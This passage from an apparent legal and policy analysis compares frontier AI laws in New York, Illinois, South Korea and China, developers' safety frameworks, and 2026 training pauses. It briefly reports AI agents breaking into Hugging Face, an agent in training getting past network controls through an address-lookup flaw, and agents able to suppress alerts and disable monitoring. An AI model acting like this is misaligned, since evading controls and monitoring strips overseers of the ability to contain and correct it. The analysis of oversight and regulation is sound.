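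Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the change in covered developers as a narrowing. That is true for most companies, because a young laboratory can spend $100 million on training before it earns much revenue. But the original definition of a frontier model also required the training run to cost more than $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, more large runs would have fallen below that threshold, and a rich company that trained its models efficiently might have avoided the law. The amended act covers such a company because it counts only operations and revenue.

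The original version also covered distilled models, which developers make by training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. It applied to those that cost more than $5 million to produce, even if they used far fewer than 10^26 operations. The amended act has no equivalent rule, so a developer could distil most of a dangerous capability into a small model and release it without a transparency report.

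### The filing that can stop a release

The amended act still contains one procedural rule that bars a developer from going ahead unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. This rule covers more activities than the old ban did because it applies to development as well as deployment. A company that trained a model at a data centre in New York would need to file even if it never planned to sell the model.

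The developer must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. A privately held company has to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. If a new investor bought a 6% stake and the company forgot to update its filing, its statement would no longer be current, and it would be operating all its frontier models in the state unlawfully.

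The regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services. It cannot reject a complete statement because of what a model can do. Registration opened in November 2026, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the department wants developers to register by 1 January 2027.

The penalty for missing the deadline is small. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge a company $1,000 for each day without a valid filing, plus the assessments it owes. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue takes in $1,000 about every 16 seconds. The attorney general could perhaps also seek up to $1 million by arguing that a disclosure statement is a document the company had to transmit. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson declined to give details about how the state would act against companies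 that fail to register.

A large company is unlikely to skip the form to save effort, so the filing requirement will almost never delay a release. Its main use is to give the state a list of developers, a contact at each one, and money for oversight.

### Whether the regulator could restore a limit

DIGIT may adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act. It may also consider further reporting and publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. The act's examples are information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and copies of developers' frameworks. California's SB 53 has no close equivalent to this power.

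A rule that forbade unreasonably risky deployments would nevertheless be very vulnerable in court. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state agency's restrictions on indoor smoking because the agency had made a broad policy choice that belonged to the legislature. The court gave weight to the legislature's repeated failure to agree on such restrictions. DIGIT would be in a worse position because the legislature passed a deployment ban and then repealed it. The act's examples also all concern information, which suggests that legislators had additional disclosure in mind.

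DIGIT probably could not require a waiting period before launch so that it could read a developer's transparency report first. The act lets a developer publish that report at the moment of deployment, and a regulation cannot prohibit what the statute allows.

A more modest rule might survive a legal challenge. The act already requires frameworks to describe how a developer reviews its safeguards when it decides whether to deploy. DIGIT could require every framework to state the conditions under which the company will not deploy. Because developers must comply with their frameworks, each company would have a duty to halt deployment under the conditions it chose. DIGIT could argue that this only adds detail to an existing requirement. Developers would object that the act requires them to describe how they decide, not to commit to a particular outcome, and a court could side with either. Even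 if the rule survived, a company could set its limit so high that no model would reach it.

DIGIT doesn't appear to have published any draft rule of this kind. By November 2026 the department had issued guidance that included quarterly deadlines for developers to submit summaries of the risks of internal use, according to National Law Review. Marc Gilman, the office's deputy director for the act, became its first full-time employee only in September.

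Enforcement is developing faster than the rules. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026), and her office has a portal for whistleblowers in technology companies. The Paypers reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review frameworks. The centre's tests could show that a company has broken its promises, but the centre cannot order the company to halt deployment.

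The attorney general may still be able to get an injunction. The amended act does not limit remedies under other laws, and a long-standing provision of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in business. Selling a model to many customers in breach of the developer's own framework would plausibly qualify. But the provision is aimed at continuing conduct, so it would be harder to use before a launch than California's Unfair Competition Law.

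### The test case under both texts

Suppose the invented developer had planned to release its model in New York on 20 March 2026, while the original act was in force. Its training run of 3 x 10^26 operations would very likely have cost more than $100 million at market prices, so the company would have been a large developer.

The ban would probably have forbidden the release, given the safeguards' 8% failure rate. A successful biological attack could easily kill more than 100 people, better safeguards were apparently possible, and the company's own framework required them for a model like this one. The developer's best defence would have been that no particular attack was a probable consequence of the release. It could also have argued that its release would not be a substantial factor because an attacker could get the same help from the rival's product. But more than one company can contribute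 substantially to the same harm, which weakens that argument.

If the attorney general had learned of the test results, she could have asked a court for an injunction and a penalty of up to $10 million, or 0.5% of the company's revenue. The developer could not have avoided liability by rewriting its framework to accept a 10% failure rate, because the court would have applied the statute's standard. Such a last-minute change would also have made the company look worse.

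If the developer instead released the model on 20 January 2027, the amended act would apply. Suppose it filed its disclosure statement, paid its assessment and published a transparency report describing the biological risk. If it left its framework unchanged, the release would still break the law, because the framework requires stronger safeguards. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million.

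But in New York, as in California, a developer can avoid a violation by publishing a weaker framework before the launch. The attorney general would then have no violation of the RAISE Act to sue over, even though the model, the safeguards and the danger are the same as in March.

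## Audits, filings and suspension orders in Illinois, South Korea and China

Illinois has adopted the independent audit requirement that New York's legislators dropped from their bill. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the annual audit as a notable difference from the California and New York laws. South Korea and China rely more on officials, who can order a company to stop. China's officials also screen public AI services before launch, though mostly for the content they produce rather than for catastrophic risk.

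### What an Illinois auditor examines

Illinois SB 315, now called the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines frontier models, large frontier developers, catastrophic risk and deployment almost exactly as SB 53 does. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

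The auditor checks the developer's compliance with Section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and honest statements about them all. The audit report must state whether the developer "has substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend any improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority.

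The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe to release. If a framework allows safeguards to fail in 10% of attempts, the auditor checks whether they failed more often than that. An auditor could criticise a framework that contains no real protocols, because Illinois uses California's definition of a framework, which requires protocols. But a company that follows a detailed but lax framework can expect a clean report.

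The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The act doesn't mention access to the model, so to find out how often the safeguards fail, an auditor may have to rely on the company's own test records. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. Illinois has no equivalent of the auditor registry that California is setting up.

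### What follows a bad audit

The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may also redact the version they see.

An adverse audit finding does not require the developer to stop anything, or even to follow the auditor's recommendations. The act penalises a developer for failing to have an audit, but an adverse finding is not itself a violation.

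If the auditor reports that the company released a model in breach of its framework, the attorney general has good evidence for a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. California's attorney general has to find such evidence through whistleblowers and subpoenas. But the annual audit reviews past conduct, so a company could release a model in February and not receive the auditor's criticism until December. The act also sets no date by which the first auditor must finish.

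The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three state laws together move American regulation towards something comparable to the EU's AI Act, but the resemblance is slight when it comes to halting deployment. A signatory to the EU Code has to find the risk acceptable before it proceeds, whereas an Illinois auditor checks afterwards whether the company did what it had written down. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* is more accurate in describing an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks, which it also sees in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

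SB 315 does not provide for injunctions, but it preserves remedies under other laws. The Illinois attorney general could seek an injunction under the state's consumer fraud act, which covers unfair or deceptive practices. That would be harder than in California, because the Illinois statute does not generally cover business practices just because they are unlawful. The state would have to show that a release that breached the framework was unfair to consumers or misled them.

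### Illinois in 2027

The act takes effect a year before its framework and audit duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the state disclosure requirement and the whistleblower rules among the duties that start on 1 January 2027. The disclosure requirement is a procedural bar like New York's, with much the same contents and the same $1,000 daily penalty, but developers must renew the statement every year instead of every two.

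A developer that already publishes a framework for California might break it in 2027, before the duty to comply takes effect. The attorney general could try to use the penalties section, which covers any large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and has no start date of its own. The developer would have the better argument, since the act expressly dates the duty from 2028. But the rule against false statements is not delayed, so a company that broke its framework in 2027 and told the public it had followed it could be penalised for the claim, though probably not for the release.

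### South Korea's threshold and duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026) describes it as modelled on the EU's AI Act but less strict, and argues that the science ministry then narrowed the law further through rule-making.

The act has separate safety duties for the largest systems. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, the criteria include more than 10^26 training operations, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The computing threshold is the same as California's, but a large training run alone doesn't appear to trigger the duties.

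The duties may never have applied to anyone. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that when the act took effect, the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. OpenAI was by then bound by California's law, which has the same computing threshold, so either the Korean act's other criteria exclude models above that threshold or the ministry lacked reliable figures for how much computing developers had used.

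A company that meets the criteria must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle, and set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety accidents. It must also submit the results to the minister of science and ICT, according to NYCU, a university in Taiwan. Like Article 55 of the EU's act, these duties do not specify how much risk may remain.

### Whether the Korean ministry can suspend a model

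Published summaries disagree on the grounds for suspension and corrective orders under South Korea's AI Basic Act. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) states that the ministry can order the suspension of a service that threatens safety. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* refers to the minister's "suspension or corrective order" without giving danger as the ground. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* ties the corrective order to a violation of the act.

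The statute supports Chambers. The power is in Article 40, which the official translation by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025) titles "Fact-finding investigations". If an investigation finds that a company has violated the act, the minister may order it to take the measures needed to stop or correct the violation, so strictly speaking the order suspends the violation.

The result would often be the same under either reading. If a company kept selling a model without having assessed its risks, the violation would last as long as the sales did, and the minister could reasonably order the company to take the model offline until it had assessed them. But if the company had taken every required step and the model was still dangerous, the minister would have to argue that the mitigation was too poor to count as mitigation. The Commission would face the same problem with a company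 that has not signed the EU Code. If Cooley's reading were right, the minister could rely on the danger alone.

A company that ignores the order faces an administrative fine of up to 30 million won (about $21,000), roughly 0.001 per cent of annual revenue for the developer in the test case. A company that fails to mitigate a risk can be fined only after it disobeys an order. A Korean company would probably obey anyway, because it has to deal with the ministry for years, but a foreign company with few Korean customers might not.

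South Korea also has a grace period of at least a year, until January 2027 at the earliest. Cooley mentions only the fines, but the Korean law firm Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration both report that it also covers fact-finding investigations. This matters a great deal because an order depends on an investigation. The ministry keeps an exception for serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations. If officials wait for actual harm before they use the exception, they can't prevent a first attack with a dangerous model.

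### China's filing rule

China has no statute on frontier models. Park notes that Chinese authorities have regulated particular applications, such as generative AI and deepfakes, and thinks a general AI law that Chinese scholars proposed in 2024 is unlikely to pass. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are the rule most likely to keep a model off the Chinese market. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August.

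Article 17 of the Measures applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. The article does not expressly require this before launch, and the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, which it applies to the filing, give companies ten working days after a service starts. The regulator nevertheless treats the filing for generative AI as an approval. The company submits its assessment to the provincial office, officials test the model, and the company waits to launch publicly until they accept the filing. China's procedural bar therefore comes more from administrative practice than from the wording of the Measures.

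The Chinese review is much more demanding than the American forms, because officials examine the model's answers and can require the company to fix them.

They look mainly at content. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, lists 31 risks in five groups:

- violations of "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert the state;
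- discrimination;
- commercial violations, such as the theft of trade secrets;
- infringement of other people's rights, including privacy;
- answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. They ask at least 300 more from a bank of questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse 95% of them. The document also advises providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it includes no test for these behaviors.

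The Measures do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train a dangerous model and have its own engineers use it to write code for months without filing anything. It is less clear whether the Measures cover publishing a model's weights, because they regulate services and a file that anyone can download may not count as one.

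After launch, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or adjust the model, and report to the authorities. Article 21 refers violations to China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws provide no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning and order a correction, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the circumstances are serious. They don't have to show a risk of mass casualties to suspend it. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked at the network level.

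Later Chinese documents cover extreme risks more fully. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers loss of human control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is non-binding guidance. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to improving the monitoring and assessment of AI risks but does not set a limit for any model. China does not appear to have adopted a binding rule that forbids the release of a frontier model because of catastrophic risk.

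This makes China's system a general licence to operate. It can block a harmless model for giving the wrong answer about a political event and approve a dangerous one that does well on the test questions. The strongest safety argument for such a system is that a regulator with the power to refuse models could start testing them for biological risk fairly quickly. California or Illinois would need a new statute to do the same.

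### The test case in three jurisdictions

If the hypothetical developer released its model in Illinois in February 2028 with its framework unchanged, it would violate SB 315 for the same reason it violates the California and New York laws. The auditor should notice the breach, perhaps months later, and the state would then receive a redacted report. If the developer had first published a weaker framework, the auditor would probably report substantial compliance. If the release came in February 2027 instead, the developer would have no framework duty to violate and could go ahead once it had its disclosure statement and an honest transparency report.

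Suppose the developer sells access to South Korean users from abroad. Its $2 billion in revenue is well above the 1 trillion won (about $662 million) at which a foreign company without a Korean office may have to appoint a local representative. Its 3 x 10^26 operations exceed the computing threshold, and a model that helps with biological weapons could plausibly affect the right to life on a large scale. If the ministry agrees that the model meets all the criteria, the developer has to assess the biological risk, mitigate it and submit the results. They could then disagree, as under Article 55 in the EU, over whether the developer's safeguards count as mitigation. If the ministry found that they did not, it could order the developer to restrict the model until the safeguards improve. During the grace period, the ministry probably wouldn't investigate unless someone had been hurt.

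In China, the developer would need a local company to run the service, and in practice could not open it to the public until the regulator accepted the filing. The tests for the filing might not reveal the 8% failure rate. If ten of the 300 questions that the model should refuse concerned biological weapons, it could answer all ten, refuse the other 290 and still pass with 96.7%. The official questions may also lack the tricks that attackers use to get round safeguards. If officials did find the weakness, they could reject the filing without proving that the risk was unreasonable or that the developer had broken a promise. They could also reject it because of the political content of the model's answers.

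## Developers' own stopping rules and the pauses of 2026

In California and New York, and in Illinois from 2028, a large developer has to hold back a dangerous model only if its own framework requires it. Signatories to the EU Code also define their own risk tiers, under Measure 4.1. Whether the law requires a company to halt therefore depends largely on the rules that company has written for itself. Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop, but withdrew it in February 2026. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both still paused training or held back models, and neither cited a law as the reason.

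### What the frameworks promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy models that reach High "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". Models that reach Critical also require "safeguards to sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development, irrespective of deployment plans". If those safeguards did not exist, this rule would seem to require OpenAI to stop training, though the clause doesn't mention a pause.

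Both rules depend on what "sufficiently" means. OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to make the requirement stronger in practice, but a critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

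OpenAI also made an exception for competition, under which it may "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to the press report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

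The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. Google also reserved the option to make its adoption of the protocols depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Meta went further in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, promising to stop developing any model in its highest risk category. But a model qualified for that category only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, so a competitor's equally capable product could disqualify it.

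In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and describes these frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

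Anthropic's promise was still fairly firm in May 2025. Under that version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that was well short of the capability thresholds. If the model had passed one, Anthropic had to install the required safeguards and carry out a follow-up assessment before deploying it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 24 February 2026, ended the company's unilateral pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic no longer promises to do so when it has no significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it publishes safety goals and regular reports on the risk from its models. According to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026), version 3.1 added that the company would "remain free to take measures such as pausing the development" of its systems whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company already has that freedom,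 so the addition creates no obligation that a regulator could enforce.

Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It also had a practical problem with its thresholds, because a rule that triggers a pause at a threshold works badly if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like.

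The other reason was competition. The argument is that if one careful developer stops and the rest carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes a broader version of this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that a general pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

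Supporters and critics disagree about how much changed. One supporter, who had pushed for the new version from inside Anthropic, argues in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The supporter accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replied in the LessWrong discussion of the post that Anthropic could have written a conditional policy from the start if it had meant one, and that moving from an unconditional to a conditional policy was a massive change.

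The critic is right about the legal effect. Under SB 53, a company that has made an unconditional promise must openly amend its framework before it can lawfully go ahead, whereas no amendment is needed if the framework already lets the company proceed once a rival catches up.

The policy still has some internal checks. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request outside review of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers. The Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to a Swedish summary, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Anthropic also met its safety goal of developing an automated method for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier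 Safety Roadmap Updates*. This was a research goal, and no release depended on it.

### Which document the law enforces

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now have a second document for legal compliance. Nathan Calvin, the critic of OpenAI quoted earlier on SB 53, complains that Anthropic was the first to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the list that includes this complaint. Amodei answered Calvin with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, including its support for SB 53, its strict filtering of biological content and its delay in releasing a model called Mythos.

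OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

Those extra practices may not be enforceable. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own frontier AI framework, and a developer with two documents will argue that this means the one it wrote to satisfy the law. If that is right, Anthropic's change of policy in February did not by itself alter its duties in California, because those duties came from the other document. A promise to halt made only in the voluntary document would also have no direct force under SB 53. The Midas Project based its February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could now answer a similar complaint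 by pointing to the newer document.

The argument has limits. SB 53 requires the statutory framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, so if Calvin's description is accurate, the attorney general could ask whether Anthropic's document is adequate. The rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements outside the compliance document, so a company that broke its voluntary policy while publicly claiming to follow it could still be liable for that claim.

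### What the companies stopped

OpenAI first paused work in July, right after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It suspended the use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then restored the work piece by piece. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a longer pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

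In September an agent in training got past OpenAI's network controls through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirms that the company also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

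Amodei later announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He also announced a pause in general releases (reported in Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

| Date in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | Stated reason | Law given as the reason |
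|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | To secure research systems and extend monitoring after the Hugging Face attack and early signs of Critical cyber capability | None |
| From 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, for 11 days | An agent had gained limited internet access | None |
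| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More time needed to meet safety standards | None |
| November, until January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks | To protect the weights better and improve alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend) | None |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | To let safety and security measures keep up with development | None |

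Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training in August, and Meta delayed a Muse model.

A company may have a legal duty that it doesn't mention. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra was a Critical model, its framework required safeguards during development, and SB 53 may have made that requirement legally binding. OpenAI and Anthropic also accepted Measure 4.2 when they signed the EU Code. Neither company's stated reasons show how much these duties influenced its decision. The clearest case of a government forcing a halt in 2026 was the June suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, which resulted from a federal export order rather than a frontier AI law.

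The pauses also went beyond what the written rules clearly required. OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Anthropic's delay came after it decided to require a higher standard before training its next generation of models, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Both companies stopped training or internal research, activities that the American state laws barely regulate.

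### Whether the pauses were real

Outsiders have trouble checking a pause. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to resume. The company had released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, so it still had new products to sell during the delay.

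But the same blogger found some evidence that the delay was real. In a 26 October filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic had already told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month. A false statement in that filing could bring legal liability, so the blogger accepts that the company delayed something.

The pauses also had drawbacks for the developers. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it paused without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's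 new policy is meant to avoid that disadvantage. Anthropic's November delay shows that a company will sometimes accept it anyway, but a company that pauses voluntarily could also decide to continue.

Anthropic has adopted a narrower rule of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The Tech Trenches blogger objects that the company decides which research counts as safety work. The objection is fair, though a fixed number of days is easier to check than a promise to wait until the safeguards are adequate.

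### Releasing a Critical model to fewer people

OpenAI did not withhold GPT-6 Astra after rating it Critical for cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

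Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations. It then gave paying customers a version that refuses advanced requests for help with hacking. On 5 November it released a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers for authorised security work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classified as high severity.

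OpenAI's framework permits restricted access to a Critical model because it requires safeguards, not a ban. The EU Code also lists restricted access among the possible responses to an unacceptable risk. This approach suits cybersecurity well, since defenders need the same capability to repair their systems before attackers find the flaws. It would suit biological weapons less well, because a software update can't fix people's vulnerability to a biological attack.

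A restricted release is safe only if the restrictions hold. The public version of Astra depends on refusals, which users may learn to get round. GPT-6 Cyber depends on OpenAI choosing its customers carefully, and this matters more because OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers in its security programme.

### Whether self-written thresholds make the duty empty

These documents readily support the case against laws that rely on companies' own thresholds. A company can define "sufficient" safeguards loosely, let its own managers decide whether it has them, and excuse itself when a rival releases something similar. It can also rewrite its policy. Anthropic had published eight versions of its policy by the end of May 2026, four of them in roughly the previous three months. The most recent version revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

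A company that writes its own rule can respond to a breach by relaxing the rule. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. That may well be a good reason, and the three-day delay did little harm.

Defenders of this approach reply that weakening a published promise has consequences. Critics could quote Anthropic's old pledge against the company because the earlier versions are public. In the EU, the AI Office receives a signatory's new criteria within days and can challenge them. Since SB 53 took effect, a missed deadline like the one in 2024 would break the law if the deadline were in the company's statutory framework.

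Public assurances can also create liability outside SB 53. In its suit against OpenAI, the California Department of Justice alleges that the company told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while missing signs that its agents had escaped. Attorney General Bonta also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including, the Associated Press reports, an October admission that agents in internal use could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If he wins, companies will have a strong reason to do what they say they do, but also a reason to say less publicly.

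Outside assessors should make breaches harder to hide. In November OpenAI gave four organisations access to some of its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR could discover that OpenAI is ignoring its own rules, but the arrangement as described gives METR no power to stop the run.

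The reply is convincing about secret breaches but much less so about open changes. Anthropic withdrew its pledge publicly, explained why, and accepted the criticism. No regulator is known to have objected. If a company is willing to do that, publication and liability only make it announce the change first. The duty to follow a framework does catch careless or dishonest companies, but it can't preserve a limit that a company has openly decided to give up.

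Amodei expects competition to help raise standards. He says he tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's own standard is still inadequate, so rivals that copy it will not be safe enough either. A commercial advantage from good practices also gives a company little reason to keep a rule that would stop it from selling its best model.

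OpenAI now proposes shared thresholds, which would more directly address the problem of companies falling behind because they are careful. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each agreed level of capability. OpenAI wants to base these levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits.

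### The test case under two companies' rules

If the invented developer had borrowed OpenAI's rules for its framework, its managers would struggle to show that safeguards that fail in 8% of attempts had sufficiently minimised the biological risk. They would probably turn to the exception for a rival's release. The rival sells a similar model, but the developer would still have to judge that its own release did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

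That would be difficult. Suppose each company blocks an account after ten suspicious attempts, the rival's safeguards also fail 8% of the time, and attempts are independent. An attacker with an account at each company would have about an 81% chance of success, compared with about 57% with an account only at the rival. If the developer released the model anyway, California's attorney general could argue that the developer had not met the conditions of its own exception.

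If the developer had instead copied Anthropic's approach and promised to pause only while it had a significant lead, it would not have to pause under that promise, because its rival already sells a similar model. Unless another part of its framework required stronger safeguards, it could release the model in California without breaking a promise or publishing an amendment. Its transparency report would still have to summarise the biological risk. In the EU, if it had signed the Code, it would also have to persuade the AI Office that a competitor's product justifies calling the risk acceptable.

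## Federal power in the United States: the June 2026 export order and the bills in Congress

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline with a letter based on export-control law. Some members of Congress want to replace such orders with an emergency power designed for AI. Their main bill would also determine how much of the AI law in California, New York and Illinois remains in force.

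### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model for cybersecurity work. Before the launch, testers including the US government had spent thousands of hours looking for ways around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The administration had also tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing the model it was worried about, according to an Axios report relayed by 9to5Mac.

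On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a directive that barred every foreign national from both models. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. The directive took effect immediately, as Free Press Journal noted, and Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers and kept its other models available.

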